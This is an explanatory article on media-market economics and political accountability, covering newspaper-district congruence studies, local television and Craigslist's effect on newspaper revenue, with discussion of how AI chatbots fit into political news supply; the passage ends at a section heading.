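# Media Market Economics and AI Assistants as a Source of Political Information

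## How news markets work and where AI assistants enter them

Media economics is the study of how the costs, revenues, competition and ownership of news organisations shape the news they supply. Since about 2000, a growing number of economists have also studied how that news affects what citizens learn about politics, how they vote, and whether officials behave differently when reporters cover them. The last question concerns political accountability, the degree to which voters reward or punish officials for their actions and so lead them to act as their constituents want.

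AI assistants, often called chatbots, are commercial conversational systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that answer questions in their own words, often after searching the web. Some readers now get news through them rather than directly from the organisations that report it. Most of the evidence on news and politics comes from newspapers, radio and television, so how far it applies to assistants depends on which parts of the news market they change.

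### Why markets supply too little political reporting

A newspaper pays reporters to find, check and write a story before it sells a single copy, and that cost stays the same however many people read it. Each further copy costs only paper and delivery, or almost nothing online. In their survey *The Political Economy of Mass Media*, Prat and Strömberg (2011) model a profit-seeking newspaper with these costs and find that it gives most coverage to matters that concern large groups. An investigation that costs $50,000 comes to $1 a reader in a city with 50,000 readers and $25 a reader in a town with 2,000, so a newspaper has less financial reason to investigate the town's mayor, even if the town's mayor is worse.

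Competitors can also copy news cheaply. US law protects a reporter's wording but lets anyone use the facts. James Hamilton, a Stanford economist who wrote *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), a book on the economics of investigative journalism, told ProMarket that a reporter can spend six months on a regulatory agency and see somebody else repurpose the article five minutes after publication. Such repackaging is common. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of the economics of online news, cites research finding that less than a third of what French online news media produced in 2013 was original reporting. Facts come close to what economists call a public good, because one person's use of a fact doesn't reduce what is available to others, and its producer cannot easily exclude people who have not paid.

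Readers also have little incentive to follow political news. Suppose that a corrupt mayor's padded contracts cost a city of 50,000 adults $2 million a year, or $40 each. A resident who buys the newspaper, reads about the contracts and votes against the mayor helps to save $40 for each of her neighbours, including those who read nothing. Economists call this benefit to third parties a positive externality, and no one pays the newspaper for it. Her own $40 gives her little reason to read, because if her vote has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the election, her expected return from being informed is less than half a cent. Anthony Downs reached this conclusion in 1957 and predicted that voters would remain rationally ignorant, because the effort of learning about politics outweighs the benefit to them (recounted in Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2025).

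Prat and Strömberg say that people read political news partly for entertainment, such as coverage of scandals, and partly because it is useful to them, since a new road or a school voucher scheme may change a household's plans. Accountability is then a by-product of newspapers sold for other reasons, and nothing ensures that the market produces the right amount of accountability.

Hamilton has tried to estimate the gap. In 1998 police in Washington, D.C. shot 32 people, 12 of whom died. *The Washington Post* spent about eight months on a series about these shootings, which Hamilton estimates cost $487,000. The police chief then tightened the rules on firing at cars and added 100,000 hours of training, and the following year deaths fell to four. FuJo's *Investigative Journalists As Democracy's Detectives* (2016) reproduces Hamilton's calculation, which values the eight averted deaths at $9.2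 million each, the figure that US regulators use, and subtracts $4.2 million for training. The result is more than $140 of public benefit in the first year for each dollar spent on reporting, but the *Post* received almost none of that benefit as revenue.

The calculation assumes the series caused the whole fall in deaths. The police chief did credit the newspaper, but the series followed a surge in shootings, and surges sometimes subside by themselves. Even if the reforms had saved one life instead of eight, the result would be about $10 in public benefit per dollar spent. The exact ratio is doubtful, but there is much less doubt that the public benefit exceeded the private revenue.

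Demand for serious reporting may also be stronger than newsrooms think. Capozza and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer used near-random differences in when readers hit a paywall. Readers were highly willing to pay for stories on local politics and public health, and click data badly understated the demand for investigations. Part of the shortage may therefore come from publishers following clicks, and they could profitably reduce it by tracking subscriptions more closely. Publishers would still not be paid for the benefit to people who never subscribe.

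More information is not always better for voters. Prat and Strömberg review models in which voters see an official's decisions long before they see the results. The official then has a motive to do what looks competent and ignore private evidence that points the other way. Coverage can also pull effort towards visible tasks. If reporters cover potholes but not water mains, a mayor seeking re-election will focus on potholes. Prat and Strömberg treat these cases as exceptions and conclude that voters generally gain from more information.

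### From revenue to the conduct of officials

The argument so far is that revenue and competition affect what and how much news organisations report, that this reporting affects what citizens know, and that what citizens know affects what officials do. In *Media Coverage and Political Accountability*, Strömberg sorts the empirical research by much the same steps and argues that public broadcasting and regulation may correct the under-provision of news.

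The middle of the chain has a simple mathematical form in Prat and Strömberg's model. For any group of voters,

s = m × q

where *s* is the share of the group that is informed about an issue, *m* is the share that uses the news medium, and *q* is the chance that a user comes across the relevant information, which rises with the amount of coverage. If 40% of a town reads the newspaper and half of those readers come across its report on the mayor's contracts, 20% of the town is informed. Votes in a well-informed group respond more strongly to how an incumbent performs, so the incumbent puts more effort into serving that group. The multiplication matters. Heavy coverage that nobody reads informs no one, and neither does a medium that everyone uses but that carries nothing about the mayor.

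A study of one step in the chain therefore cannot establish the others. A newspaper may cut its staff without voters knowing less, for example, and officials may not change course even when voters learn something. Few studies follow all the steps in one setting. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) comes closest, tracing the effects of US press coverage on voters' knowledge, then on legislators' work and federal spending.

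### How researchers separate cause from correlation

Imagine two towns of equal size. In the first, most residents are well off and follow politics; in the second, few do. Residents of the first town buy enough newspapers to fund two council reporters. They also go to public meetings and vote out bad mayors, and would do so even without the newspaper. A researcher who compared the towns would find more coverage and better government in the first, and would wrongly attribute the better government to the reporters. Such a comparison can also understate the reporters' effect. If a scandal drew reporters to the second town, coverage would appear alongside bad government.

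Statistical adjustment helps only where researchers can measure the differences that matter, and they can rarely measure how interested a town's residents are in politics or how serious a scandal is. Prat and Strömberg remark that the ideal experiment would shut down all political coverage in randomly selected districts and compare them with the rest. No one would permit this, so researchers look for substitutes.

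A **natural experiment** is a real event that changes one thing, such as news coverage, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), whose work Prat and Strömberg summarise, used the Olympic Games in this way. They recorded whether US television networks covered each of 5,212 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002, and whether the US government sent relief. A flood during the Games should be much like a flood at the same time of year without them, except that it competes with the Games for airtime. The Games crowded out disaster coverage and lowered the probability of relief, so coverage itself influenced whether officials sent aid. The method measures this effect only for marginal stories, which networks cover on a quiet day but not on a busy one. It doesn't show how coverage affects relief for a catastrophe that would lead the news in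 any week.

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change over time in places affected by an event with the change in unaffected places. Suppose turnout falls from 50% to 44% in towns that lose their newspaper, and from 51% to 49% in towns that keep theirs. The estimated effect of the loss is (44 − 50) − (49 − 51), or minus four percentage points. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the towns. The estimate depends on the assumption that turnout in both groups would have moved in parallel without the closures, which is doubtful if newspapers close where civic life is already declining.

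In a **randomised trial**, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so later differences between the groups reflect the condition and chance, and a large enough sample keeps the effect of chance small. A trial by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, which Hamilton described to ProMarket, bears on the last link of the chain. Some US state legislators received letters warning them that fact-checkers were at work in their state, others received none, and those who got the warning made more accurate statements. An experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), which bears on an earlier link, gave Chinese university students free access to the uncensored internet. Capozza and colleagues report that access alone hardly changed how much foreign news the students read, but access with a brief period of encouragement produced lasting demand and changed what the students knew and believed.

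Randomized trials of AI assistants cannot measure effects that arise only when most of the market changes its habits. A researcher can randomly give an assistant to 500 people and test what they learn, but the local newspaper will not lose its revenue because those 500 people stopped visiting its website. The history of newspapers and broadcasting is often a better guide to these market-wide effects.

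### The place of AI assistants in the chain

AI assistants bring reporting to citizens by finding, selecting, summarising and translating what others have published. They mostly do not attend council meetings, request public records or call the mayor's office, so an assistant's answer about last night's council vote usually depends on someone having been there. The technology can also help journalists produce news. According to FuJo's account of Hamilton's book, new combinations of data and algorithms may make it easier to discover stories that hold institutions to account.

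In the model, an assistant can raise *m*, because someone who would never finish a long article on the city budget may read a short answer about it and ask what a bond issue is. It can also lower *q* if readers satisfied with the answer stop visiting the publisher whose revenue paid for the article. US newspapers' advertising revenue had already fallen by 80% between 2005 and 2022. If *m* rises from 40% to 50% while *q* falls from 50% to 40%, the informed share stays at 20%. Data are therefore needed to tell whether assistants raise or lower the informed share overall. The effect also depends on whether the assistant passes the reporting on accurately and without political slant, which the model leaves out.

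The effect also depends on how many people use assistants in this way. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, put weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. Parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe accounted for much of the growth. Only 1% of respondents named AI as their main source of news. The report draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). In the United States, the Pew Research Center's August 2026 survey found a similar pattern with a looser question. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and that 65% never do.

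These shares are small compared with the total use of assistants. OpenAI says about 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, the Polish trade outlet Press.pl reports in *OpenAI* (2026). That count can't be compared directly with survey percentages, but one survey across six countries measured both overall use and use for news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 51% of respondents use an AI system weekly and 9% use one for news, or roughly one user in six.

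But "news" is probably too narrow a category to cover all the political information people get from AI. Someone who asks how a senator voted, or what a ballot measure would do, may well not think of that as getting news. In the same research, 38% of respondents had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024. Among all respondents, 57% had seen or used AI-written answers in search results in the past week, often without looking for them. The 10% figure is best read as a minimum for the share of people who encounter political information through AI.

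Young people use chatbots for news most. Weekly use is 17% among those aged 18 to 24, against 5% in the oldest group. Interest in news matters about as much as age. The Reuters Institute found weekly use of 19% among people extremely interested in news and 7% among those not very interested. Use is also above average at both political extremes (16% on the far left and 15% on the far right), which the Institute attributes largely to these groups' greater interest in news. An assistant adds most to the informed share when it reaches people who would otherwise know nothing about an issue, but so far it mainly reaches those who already read the news. Consistent with this, the most common use, reported by 42% of users, is asking a follow-up question; 35% ask for the latest news and 33% ask whether a source is reliable.

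Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of the public as a whole. This gap does not show that using chatbots builds trust, because people who already trust them are more likely to start using them. Reported trust also varies with the question asked and the group surveyed. Simon reports that 72% of people who used AI for news in nine countries trusted the answers.

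Speed and ease seem to attract users more than trust does. In Simon's survey, 64% said they use AI because it gives a faster and easier answer, and 21% because its information is more reliable than what they find elsewhere. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes encounter information they think is inaccurate. If many users tolerate errors in exchange for speed, competition between assistants may improve accuracy less than one would hope.

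## US newspaper markets and electoral districts: what local coverage changes

Newspapers sell around cities and towns, where their advertisers and readers are. Congressional districts are drawn with other factors in mind, such as equal populations, court rulings on race, partisan advantage and the safety of incumbents. How well newspaper markets match districts therefore varies from place to place, and where the match is poor, newspapers write less about the local member of Congress. Snyder and Strömberg use this mismatch as a natural experiment because it changes how much voters can read about their US House representative for reasons that, they argue, have nothing to do with the voters.

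### Measuring the fit between newspapers and districts

A newspaper's reader share in a district is the fraction of its readers who live there. An editor whose readers nearly all have the same representative has good reason to cover her. An editor whose readers have ten different representatives will print something irrelevant to most of them with every story about one. People in most counties buy several newspapers, so Snyder and Strömberg average the reader shares and give more weight to newspapers that sell more copies in the county. They call the result congruence:

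congruence = sum over newspapers of (market share in the county × reader share in the district)

In an invented county, residents buy 10,000 newspapers a day, of which 7,000 are copies of the local *Courier* and 3,000 are copies of the big-city *Herald*. The county's congressional district is home to 80% of all the *Courier*'s readers and 10% of all the *Herald*'s. Congruence is (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.1), or 0.59. If the two newspapers swapped market shares, congruence would be (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.1), or 0.31.

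Congruence runs from 0 to 1 and leaves out newspaper readership by design. Places with many newspaper readers tend to be richer, better educated and more interested in politics, so a measure that counted readers would also reflect those differences. In the model *s* = *m* × *q*, congruence stands in for *q*, the chance that a reader comes across the relevant news, and excludes *m*, the share of people who read a newspaper.

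The fit between newspaper markets and electoral districts can change sharply over a short distance, as it did in Missouri's north-western district. The main newspaper in the north of the district was the *St. Joseph News-Press*, and 93% of its readers lived in the district. People in the south read the *Kansas City Star*, which had only 18% of its readers in the district, and those in a small area to the south-east bought the *Columbia Daily Tribune*, which had 5%. All these voters had the same representative, but only those around St. Joseph had a newspaper with a strong reason to write about that person.

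### From articles to what voters know

To check whether editors respond to reader share, Snyder and Strömberg searched the archives of 161 newspapers from 1991 to 2002 for articles containing a representative's name and the word "Congress". The newspapers covered an average of 385 districts in each two-year Congress. The relationship was strong and nearly linear. As reader share goes from 0 to 1, a representative's share of the newspaper's congressional coverage rises by about 60 percentage points. Snyder and Strömberg estimated the increase at about 50 articles a year, when a typical newspaper printed about 100 a year on a representative.

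Editors didn't seem to allocate this space according to what voters needed. New members received no more coverage than others, even though voters knew them least, and members about to retire received at least as much as those seeking re-election. This fits Prat and Strömberg's view that accountability is a by-product.

Much of the coverage was still useful. Snyder and Strömberg cite political scientist Douglas Arnold's study of 25 newspapers, which found about 8,000 stories mentioning their local representatives during one Congress. The most common policy subjects were members' votes, their positions and what they tried to obtain for the district, with about 1,200 stories on each.

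Congruence also affects how much voters know. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, only 31% of respondents could name a House candidate in their district without help. Moving from congruence 0 to 1 raises that chance by 28 percentage points, about as much as the difference between a grade-school education and some college. People in well-matched areas were also 20 to 30 points more likely to place their representative on a left-right scale, rate them, or mention something they liked or disliked about them. Congruence had no clear effect on whether people recognised the incumbent's name on a list, but 92% could already do that.

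These figures compare extremes, and few districts differ that much. The standard deviation of congruence, which measures how far a typical district lies from the average, is 0.24. (The 2008 working paper's conclusion gives it as 0.45, but its summary statistics show that this is the mean.) A more realistic difference of one standard deviation therefore has about a quarter of the full effect, or seven points on name recall, which is still large given that fewer than a third of voters can name anyone.

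### Ruling out other explanations

Voters in well-matched areas may already have been more interested in politics, or may have had more interesting representatives. Snyder and Strömberg test these possibilities in several ways.

Their within-race test compares voters in different counties of the same district in the same year. These voters have the same incumbent, challenger and campaign, so a famous representative or a close contest cannot explain why those in better-matched counties know more. A move from 0 to 1 in the match still raises name recall by 33 to 42 points.

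The redistricting test tracks counties as district lines change. Suppose that a new map puts the hypothetical county into a neighbouring district, which has 40% of the *Courier*'s readers and 30% of the *Herald*'s. Congruence falls from 0.59 to (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.3), or 0.37, even though the county's residents and the newspapers they read stay the same. The 1992 redistricting raised congruence in 1,376 counties and lowered it in 1,532, by an average of 0.1 in either direction. Snyder and Strömberg fixed each newspaper's sales at their long-run average, so that only redistricting could change congruence. The effect on name recall was again about 28 points.

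This is the more convincing of the two tests for differences between places because it compares each county with itself. A county that changes district usually also gets an unfamiliar representative, which lowers name recall regardless of what the newspapers do. But this happens whether a county's congruence rises or falls, so the effect should largely cancel out.

The fit between newspapers and House districts shouldn't change what newspapers write about US senators, who represent whole states, so it shouldn't change what voters know about senators either. In this placebo test, Snyder and Strömberg found no significant relationship. The estimate for naming a senator (4 points, with a standard error of 14) is weak evidence on its own, because it is too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as the one for House candidates. The questions about which party controlled the House and the Senate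 are a better check, with estimates of 0 and 2 points and standard errors of 5 and 6. A general interest in politics therefore probably doesn't explain the main result.

### What representatives do differently

Jack Brooks of Texas represented a highly congruent district in the early 1990s, and the *Houston Chronicle* wrote about him often. In 1994 he testified before congressional committees 14 times, including eight times before the Appropriations Committee, where he argued for money for ports and other public works in his district. The *Chronicle* also extensively covered his support for a crime bill that banned assault weapons, which was unpopular in his district. He lost his seat that year, and observers partly blamed that vote.

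Snyder and Strömberg find behaviour similar to Brooks's across the House. Members testified at an average of 3.8 hearings per Congress, and a move from congruence 0 to 1 raises that number by about 46%. Testifying takes preparation and is one way members ask for local projects, so Snyder and Strömberg treat it as a sign of effort for the district.

Coverage also weakens party influence on how members of Congress vote. Using scores of how liberal or conservative each member's votes are, Snyder and Strömberg estimate that the gap between Democrats and Republicans is about 25% smaller at full congruence than at zero. This suggests that closely covered members find it harder to vote with their party when their district disagrees.

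The evidence on committees is weaker. Members from congruent districts were more likely to sit on committees that deal with local interests, such as agriculture or transport, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Snyder and Strömberg controlled for the kind of district. These members were also somewhat less likely to sit on committees that deal with broad national policy. In their published abstract, Snyder and Strömberg qualify only the committee result with "perhaps".

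The findings on members' conduct all have less support than those on voters. A representative has one voting record for the whole district, so it can't be compared across counties within the district. Redistricting also changes the district itself, including its voters, which makes a before-and-after comparison less reliable. The authors acknowledge both problems.

Finally, Snyder and Strömberg link coverage to federal spending, which they can trace to counties. Moving from congruence 0 (no fit between newspaper market and district) to 1 (perfect fit) is associated with about 10% more federal spending per head. The estimate is similar when they compare neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Total spending in their data is about $2,700 a head, so the gain from coverage is about $270 for a move from 0 to 1, and would be about $65 for a more ordinary difference of 0.24.

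Even that estimate may be too high, because in the redistricting test the spending effect falls to between 3% and 5%, and with full controls it is significant only at the 10% level. The authors argue that much federal money follows from decisions made in earlier years, so it reacts slowly when district lines move. This is plausible, but they lacked the data on new awards needed to test it.

More federal spending in a district is also an imperfect measure of good government. It shows that a representative is doing what constituents want, which is accountability in the sense used here. But taxpayers elsewhere pay for most of it, and the country would not obviously be better governed if every member secured 10% more for their district. The results on knowledge and voting are more clearly desirable.

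### State legislatures

Members of the House receive far more attention than most American politicians. Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, applied the same method to state legislatures, where attention is scarcest. He calculated congruence for every legislative district from 2000 to 2022 in every state except Nebraska, whose legislature is non-partisan, and checked it against nearly a million articles in 272 newspapers.

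State legislative districts are small, so a newspaper that dominates a city may still have few of its readers in any one district. On Wisconsin's 2020 Senate map, the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* had 81% of the market in a Milwaukee district, but only 6% of its readers lived there because it sold across the state. The *Eau Claire Leader-Telegram* had 63% of the market in its local district and 53% of its readers there. In the neighboring district along the Minnesota border, most newspaper readers bought the *St. Paul Pioneer Press*, which had little reason to cover a Wisconsin state senator.

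Congruence averages only 0.14 in these districts, so Myers reports his results for an increase of one standard deviation, 0.19, rather than an increase from 0 to 1. This is partly why his numbers look smaller than Snyder and Strömberg's.

In a 2018 survey, only 10% of respondents could name their state legislator. A rise of 0.19 in congruence raised that share by 2.9 points but had no effect on whether people knew which party controlled the state legislature or Congress. Roll-off, the share of voters who choose a president but leave the state legislative contest blank, averages about 4% in contested races, and higher congruence lowered it by 0.6 points. Roll-off in US Senate races did not change, as one would expect if local coverage of the legislator is the cause.

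Coverage also helps candidates who are moderate. Myers uses the midpoint between the two candidates on a left-right scale. When that midpoint moves right, more of the voters in the middle are closer to the Democrat, and a typical shift gains the Democrat about 2.2 points. A one-standard-deviation increase in congruence raises this gain by 16%, or roughly a third of a point. That would decide few elections, but it might influence which candidates think running is worthwhile.

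Once elected, legislators in better-matched districts do somewhat more work. The share of floor votes they miss is 0.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.3%, and they sponsor about two more bills. Their chance of a seat on a powerful committee is one percentage point higher. Sponsoring a bill is easy, and Myers does not show that these bills were any good, so missed votes are probably the better sign of effort.

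He then asks how closely legislators follow the median voter, the one in the middle of the district's political range. He compares districts that a Democrat barely won with districts that a Republican barely won. Legislators from the two groups vote very differently, even though their voters should be nearly identical and legislators who followed the median voter would vote alike. An increase of one standard deviation in congruence narrows the gap by only about 5%. In a working paper that Myers discusses, Michael Auslen similarly finds that between 2011 and 2022, legislators with more coverage were more likely to vote as their districts wished on abortion, gun control, the minimum wage and other issues.

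Myers also found that incumbents have a larger advantage at the next election where newspapers cover legislators more, a result that is harder to interpret. The advantage is about 4 points in districts with no congruence, and each standard deviation of congruence adds about one more. Snyder and Strömberg found that the advantage also rises with congruence in the House, where full congruence adds one point to an average advantage of 8 to 13.

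Voters may be rewarding incumbents who serve them better, but newspapers also write far more about incumbents than about their opponents. In the House data, higher congruence raised recall of the incumbent's name by 33 points and of the challenger's by only 12. It also made people much more likely to have read about the incumbent, with no clear effect on whether they had read about the challenger. Some of the incumbents' advantage therefore probably comes from familiarity, which would protect a bad incumbent as well as a good one. Myers says he cannot tell from his data whether voters are better off on balance. They probably are, given the gains in effort and moderation, but by less than the favourable results alone would suggest.

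### Local television

If coverage causes these effects, a good fit between districts and television markets should produce them too. Snyder and Strömberg tested this for the years up to 2004. People in well-matched television markets reported hearing more about their representative on television, but they were not significantly better at naming a candidate. The estimate was imprecise, so it doesn't rule out an effect.

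Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2022) studied the same question with later data in *Television Market Size and Political Accountability in the US House of Representatives*. Federal rules assign every US county to one of 210 television markets, and the number of districts in a market varies widely. All four of Utah's House districts are in the Salt Lake City market, while Texas has 20 markets for 36 districts. A station in a market with up to four districts mentioned each representative about 17 times a year, compared with fewer than five times in markets with 15 or more. Voters in the largest markets also scored about four points lower on basic questions about their representative, such as party affiliation.

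Coverage and knowledge changed as expected, but House members' votes mostly did not. Balles and colleagues examined about 190,000 individual votes by House members between 2005 and 2018, and used the industries and causes of each district's campaign donors to infer what the district wanted. Overall, members in well-matched television markets were no more likely to vote as their districts wished. But among members who had won their last election by less than five points, a large rise in congruence (two standard deviations, or about 0.4) increased the share of votes in line with the district by 2.7 percentage points, from an average of around 70%. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level and comes from a small part of the sample, so it may be due to chance.

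Donors are an imperfect guide to what voters want, and errors in the measure could hide a real effect. Still, the pattern makes sense, because members with safe seats have little to fear from an informed public. It also qualifies the newspaper results, since informing voters does not necessarily change how officials behave if those officials are unlikely to be voted out.

Another likely reason is the lack of television coverage. In *House Members on the News*, Huber and Tucker (2024) searched transcripts of local broadcasts across the country, divided into two-and-a-half-minute segments. In 2017, the average station mentioned a given local House member in 0.38 segments a week, or about once every two and a half weeks. In September 2018, just before the midterm elections, the figure rose to 5.78. That month, members with a well-funded challenger received 11.6 mentions a week, while those with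 a weak challenger received 1.8. Stations mostly covered election contests and barely reported a member's work in the 18 months before a campaign.

Television informs voters better about officials who represent a whole state. Some Americans live in media markets centred on a city in a neighbouring state, so their local news covers that state's governor more than their own. Moskowitz (2021), in *Local News, Information, and the Nationalization of U.S. Elections*, compared them with residents of the same state who receive in-state stations. *Can Local News Prevent the Nationalization of Politics*, Political Science Now's summary of his research, reports that viewers of in-state news were 9 percentage points more likely to know their senator's party and 11 points more likely to know their governor's. They were also 4 to 5 points more likely to split their vote between parties for president and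 governor, and 2 to 3 points more likely to do so for president and senator. These differences in ticket-splitting are large, given that only 8% or 9% of voters split their tickets in either way.

These results differ from the House results mostly because of viewer share, the television equivalent of reader share. A story about the governor concerns nearly everyone who watches an in-state station, but few viewers in a large market have reason to follow a story about one House member.

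Even so, viewers may learn facts without using them. *Local Television, Citizen Knowledge and Political Accountability*, a study of US senators based on a 2006 survey, reports that people with in-state television knew more about how their senators had voted but were no more likely to judge them by those votes. The author suggests that information picked up passively from television isn't enough to hold a senator to account. The voters Moskowitz studied did appear to act on what they learned, but splitting a ticket may need only a general impression of a candidate, and judging a voting record takes more thought.

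### What carries over to AI assistants

The share of a newspaper's readers who live in a district matters to the newspaper because space and reporters' time are scarce. An AI assistant has no such reason to prefer one district over another, since answering a question about a state senator on the Minnesota border takes about as little computing as answering one about the president. This could be a real improvement for the voters whom newspapers served worst because of where the district lines ran.

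The size of the improvement depends on what information is available. Some of it is in official records and needs no reporter. Balles and colleagues took their voting records from the Library of Congress, and Myers took most of his from an online database of state legislation. An assistant that searches such records can tell a voter how her legislator voted even if no newspaper reported it. But a voter in Brooks's district could not have learned from them what his challenger said about the crime bill, or whether the administration had bought his vote with local projects, as the *Chronicle* speculated. Someone has to ask such questions and publish the answers before an assistant can pass them on. Whether it does so accurately on local matters is a separate problem.

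Reader share still affects what reporters cover. In 2008, Snyder and Strömberg expected cheap online publishing and good search tools to make more relevant articles available to readers. But they noted that gathering news costs the same online as in print, so publishers would still favour subjects that concern many of their readers. Because a website's audience can come from anywhere, local reader shares may be smaller online than in print. *The Guardian*, for example, already had 78% of its web readers outside the UK. AI assistants face the same problem, and newspaper closures make it worse.

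People also usually have to ask an assistant for news about their representative, whereas a newspaper reader could come across it on the way to the sports pages. Elections may not lead people to ask much more often. McCrain and Peterson, in *Local elections do not increase local news demand*, found that the public pays more attention to local politics around local elections but does not turn to local news outlets any more than usual. Asking an assistant takes less effort than following a newspaper, so demand for answers could prove stronger than demand for news. The congruence studies don't test this, because they compare people whose newspapers carried more or less coverage of a representative, and none of those people had to look for the coverage.

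The effect of assistants on officials is even more doubtful. A representative can read what the local newspaper tells constituents about her, and she may behave better because she expects the coverage, but she cannot see what an assistant tells each of them in private. Assistants can influence her conduct only if she believes that many voters are asking about her record and that some will base their votes on the answers. The television results suggest that even this may not be enough in a safe seat.

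The gains from assistants should therefore be largest where good reporting or public records already exist but the local newspaper had no reason to print them, as in a badly matched district of a well-covered state. Gains should be smallest where nobody is reporting, and state legislatures are moving in that direction. The number of full-time newspaper reporters covering them fell by 34% between 2014 and 2022, according to a count that Myers cites.

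## Craigslist and newspaper closures: what happens when revenue disappears

Between 2014 and 2022, US newspapers cut statehouse reporters and their advertising revenue fell by more than half. The lost revenue may have caused the cuts, but readers' habits, technology and the economy were changing too. Craigslist, a classified advertising website, allows a better test. From 2000 it spread from San Francisco to one American city after another, and in each it took away one source of newspaper revenue while leaving most of the market unchanged.

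### How advertising paid for political reporting

Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023) gives the industry's revenue for each year since 1956. In billions of dollars, it developed as follows:

| Year | Advertising | Circulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 48.7 | 10.5 |
| 2005 | 49.4 | 10.7 |
| 2009 | 27.6 | 10.1 |
| 2014 | 22.1 | 10.7 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 11.6 |

Circulation revenue is what readers pay for copies and subscriptions. The figures are not adjusted for inflation, so circulation revenue lost purchasing power even though the dollar amount didn't fall. The later figures are also rougher, because since 2013 Pew has estimated them from the accounts of publicly traded newspaper companies, of which only four remained by 2022. Even so, the figures clearly show that readers came to supply a larger share of revenue. Advertisers supplied 82% of combined advertising and circulation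 revenue in 2000, but readers paid more than advertisers for the first time in 2020.

Classified advertisements, the short notices people used to sell cars, let flats and hire staff, brought in 40% of newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000, according to *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021). That was about $19 billion, nearly twice what readers paid. Someone with no interest in the city council would still pay to advertise a used Honda to local buyers, and the fee helped pay the reporter who covered the council.

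Publishers didn't have to spend the money that way. Djourelova and colleagues argue that many newspapers had a local monopoly on advertising, and that reporters got part of the profits in the form of time to work on political stories, which they valued more than readers or advertisers did. If so, political reporting depended on high profits and professional norms, and was an obvious thing to cut once the profits disappeared.

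### The arrival of Craigslist

Craig Newmark started Craigslist in San Francisco in 1995. It had 115 local sites by 2005 and 331 by 2008. Nearly all advertisements were free, and the sites carried no news or display advertising (the larger commercial kind). Using Craigslist's staggered arrival across local markets, Seamans and Zhu (2014), in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, found that newspapers that depended more on classifieds had to lower their rates more. They estimated that people who bought classified advertisements saved $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007, a benefit to set against the losses to political reporting.

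Djourelova and colleagues used yearbooks listing the staff of more than 1,500 daily newspapers from 1995 to 2010. They first compared changes at newspapers in counties that Craigslist entered with changes at newspapers elsewhere. This difference-in-differences comparison is weak on its own, because Craigslist opened first in large, well-connected places, where readers were also finding free news online.

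They therefore also compared newspapers that relied more on classifieds with those that relied on them less. In a hypothetical media market, the *Gazette* earns half its revenue from classifieds and the *Tribune* earns almost none. Both lose readers as broadband spreads. When Craigslist opens, the *Gazette* loses a large part of its income and the *Tribune* loses little. If the *Gazette* then cuts five jobs and the *Tribune* cuts two, the internet in general may explain two of the *Gazette*'s cuts, but the other three probably come from the lost classifieds.

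Djourelova and colleagues had no accounts for individual newspapers, so their proxy for reliance on classified advertising was whether a newspaper employed a classified advertising manager in 2000. They checked the proxy against the archives of 262 newspapers, which printed an average of just under eight pages of classifieds per issue. Newspapers with such a manager printed nearly three more pages than comparable newspapers without one. The proxy is crude, but random errors in it would normally make the estimated differences too small.

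### What newspapers cut

The table below gives the main estimates from the 2021 version of the study. The last column shows how much more each outcome changed after Craigslist arrived where newspapers relied on classifieds than where they did not.

| Outcome | Average | Extra change |
|---|---|---|
| Listed jobs per newspaper | 21.4 | −3.0 |
| Politics editors per newspaper | 0.63 | −0.15 |
| Copies sold per resident | 0.19 | −0.008 |
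| Gap between presidential and congressional vote | 11 points | −1.4 points |
| Chance of an extreme candidate in the general election | 74% | +7 points |
| Vote share of extreme candidates | 38% | +5.6 points |

Craigslist's arrival reduced jobs across all newspapers by about 6%. Newspapers without a classified manager had no significant loss, while those with one lost an additional 14%. The yearbooks used to count jobs mostly list managers and editors by title, so they probably miss many ordinary reporters. Fewer people were producing the same number of pages per issue.

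Reliant newspapers lost about a quarter of their politics editors, a category that includes anyone with "city", "local" or "government" in their title. The numbers of sports and entertainment editors did not change significantly, though the entertainment estimate is too imprecise to rule out a cut as large as the one in politics.

The articles themselves are better evidence that political coverage suffered most. Djourelova and colleagues used software to estimate the topic of each article from its opening paragraph, for two million articles. At newspapers that relied heavily on classified ads, the shares of coverage given to Congress, the federal government and foreign affairs each fell by roughly a tenth. Crime, sports and entertainment did not change significantly, and obituaries may have gained a little. Coverage of mayors and councils fell by only about 5%, an estimate significant only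 at the 10% level. This smaller decline matters because a newspaper is most likely to be the only observer when it covers local government.

The study's most quoted figure has changed since the 2021 version, which found that articles mentioning the state's members of Congress and congressional candidates fell by about 30% at newspapers reliant on classified ads relative to others. Mentions of national party leaders did not fall. Djourelova and colleagues suggested that an editor can buy a story about the president from a news agency but needs her own staff to cover the local representative. The research later appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies*. *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025) reports the newer results, in which mentions of candidates in local congressional races fell by an average of 12%, with similar declines for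 national politicians. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a gap between two groups of newspapers and the second is an average across newspapers, but 12% is the safer number to cite. The decline for national politicians also removes much of the support for the explanation about news agencies.

### How readers and voters responded

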